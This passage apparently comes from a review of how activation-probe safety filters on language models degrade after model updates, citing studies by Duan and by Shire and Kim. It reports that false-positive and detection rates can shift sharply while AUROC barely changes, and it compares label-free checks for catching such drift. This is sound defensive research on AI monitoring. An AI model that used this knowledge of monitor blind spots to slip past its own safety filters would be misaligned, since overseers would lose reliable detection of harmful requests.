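Suppose harmless prompts have an average probe score of 0 and harmful ones 3, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the two are equally common. A cutoff of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless prompts. If an update adds 1 to every score, the same cutoff flags about 9% of harmless prompts. Before the update, 82% of prompts with a score of 2 were harmful, and afterwards 18% are. Because the probability of harm at a given score has changed, this is not covariate shift for the probe, and training on the old activations with density-ratio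 weights would fit the old relationship between score and label. The AUROC stays at 0.983 because the update doesn't change the order of the scores.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested probes on two open models after 12 kinds of update, covering 2,520 combinations of model, task, update, layer and training run. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights or activations with fewer bits, lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA did so in 43%, and fine-tuning a quantised model in 54%. Across all updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information, but in 8% for probes that distinguish unsafe requests from similar safe ones.

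The information mostly survived these updates. In 42 cases that Duan examined, a probe retrained on the new activations recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC. Duan also repaired the old probes without labels by running the same prompts through the old and new models, fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applying the unchanged probe to the mapped activations. The map repaired all 111 cases that needed it, though a case counted as repaired if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or reached 0.70.

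### Which checks catch a damaging update

A filter's false-positive rate can rise sharply while its AUROC barely changes. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set each probe's cutoff to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying language model with a later public version. In the worst case, updating from the base version of Mistral-7B to its instruction-trained version raised the false-positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by only 0.0058.

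Updating the underlying model can also make a filter miss more harmful prompts. Between two instruction-trained versions of Mistral-7B, the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while AUROC went from 0.978 to 0.973. A platform that monitors only complaints about wrongly blocked prompts would see fewer complaints and could conclude that the filter had improved.

Shire and Kim counted an update as damaging if it at least doubled the false-positive rate or cut it by at least half. Updates were damaging in eight of nine tests in one group, where most tests replaced a base model with an instruction-trained one. They were damaging in three of nine tests in a second group, which covered later releases and steps of post-training. The second group is closer to the updates a company would make to a deployed chatbot. The groups also differed in prompt formatting, so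 the kind of update may not explain the gap.

They then compared checks that need no new labels, on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer from the first group:

| Check | Damaging cases flagged | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC fell by 0.05 or more, or is below 0.70 | 1.9% | 0% |
| Estimated false-positive rate doubled or halved | 91.8% | 10.2% |
| Counted false-positive rate doubled or halved | 93.6% | 11.4% |
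| KS test on the scores | 96.6% | 45.7% |

The AUROC check uses labelled prompts that the developer already has. The other three checks use stored harmless prompts, which the developer runs through the old and new models. The estimated rate comes from the mean and standard deviation of these prompts' scores, assuming the scores follow a normal distribution. The counted rate is the share of these prompts that score above the cutoff.

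The KS test raises so many alarms on harmless updates because it reacts to any change in the scores. In the example above, an update that adds only 0.2 to every score opens a gap of 0.08 between the distributions, which is enough to trigger an alarm with 1,000 prompts. But the false-positive rate rises only from 1% to 1.7%. Counting is as simple as the KS test and measures what matters to the developer, so it is the better choice here.

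Resetting the cutoff on the stored harmless prompts brought the false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target, but did not always restore detection. In the worst case, the probe caught 71.3% of harmful prompts before the update and 62.6% after the reset. Duan's label-free map was less reliable at restoring the false-positive rate. With one way of fitting the map, the rate was still off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests, so a developer who maps the activations still has to check the cutoff.

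Shire and Kim also found much smaller AUROC losses after LoRA fine-tuning than Duan did, with a median of about 0.009 compared with 0.037. The two studies used different models, tasks and layers, and neither explains the gap. Both used models with at most 9 billion parameters, so the size of these effects in the largest models is unknown.

A deployed filter may face new texts and a new model at the same time. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tests "anchored" probes, which represent each activation by its similarity to the activations of a fixed set of reference texts, so that a probe can be used on different models. When only the texts changed, anchoring raised AUROC from 63.0 to 75.3 (out of 100) for probes moved from one set of mathematics problems to another. It made no real difference between two safety datasets, BeaverTails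 and Toxic-chat (77.9 for anchored probes and 78.3 for ordinary ones).
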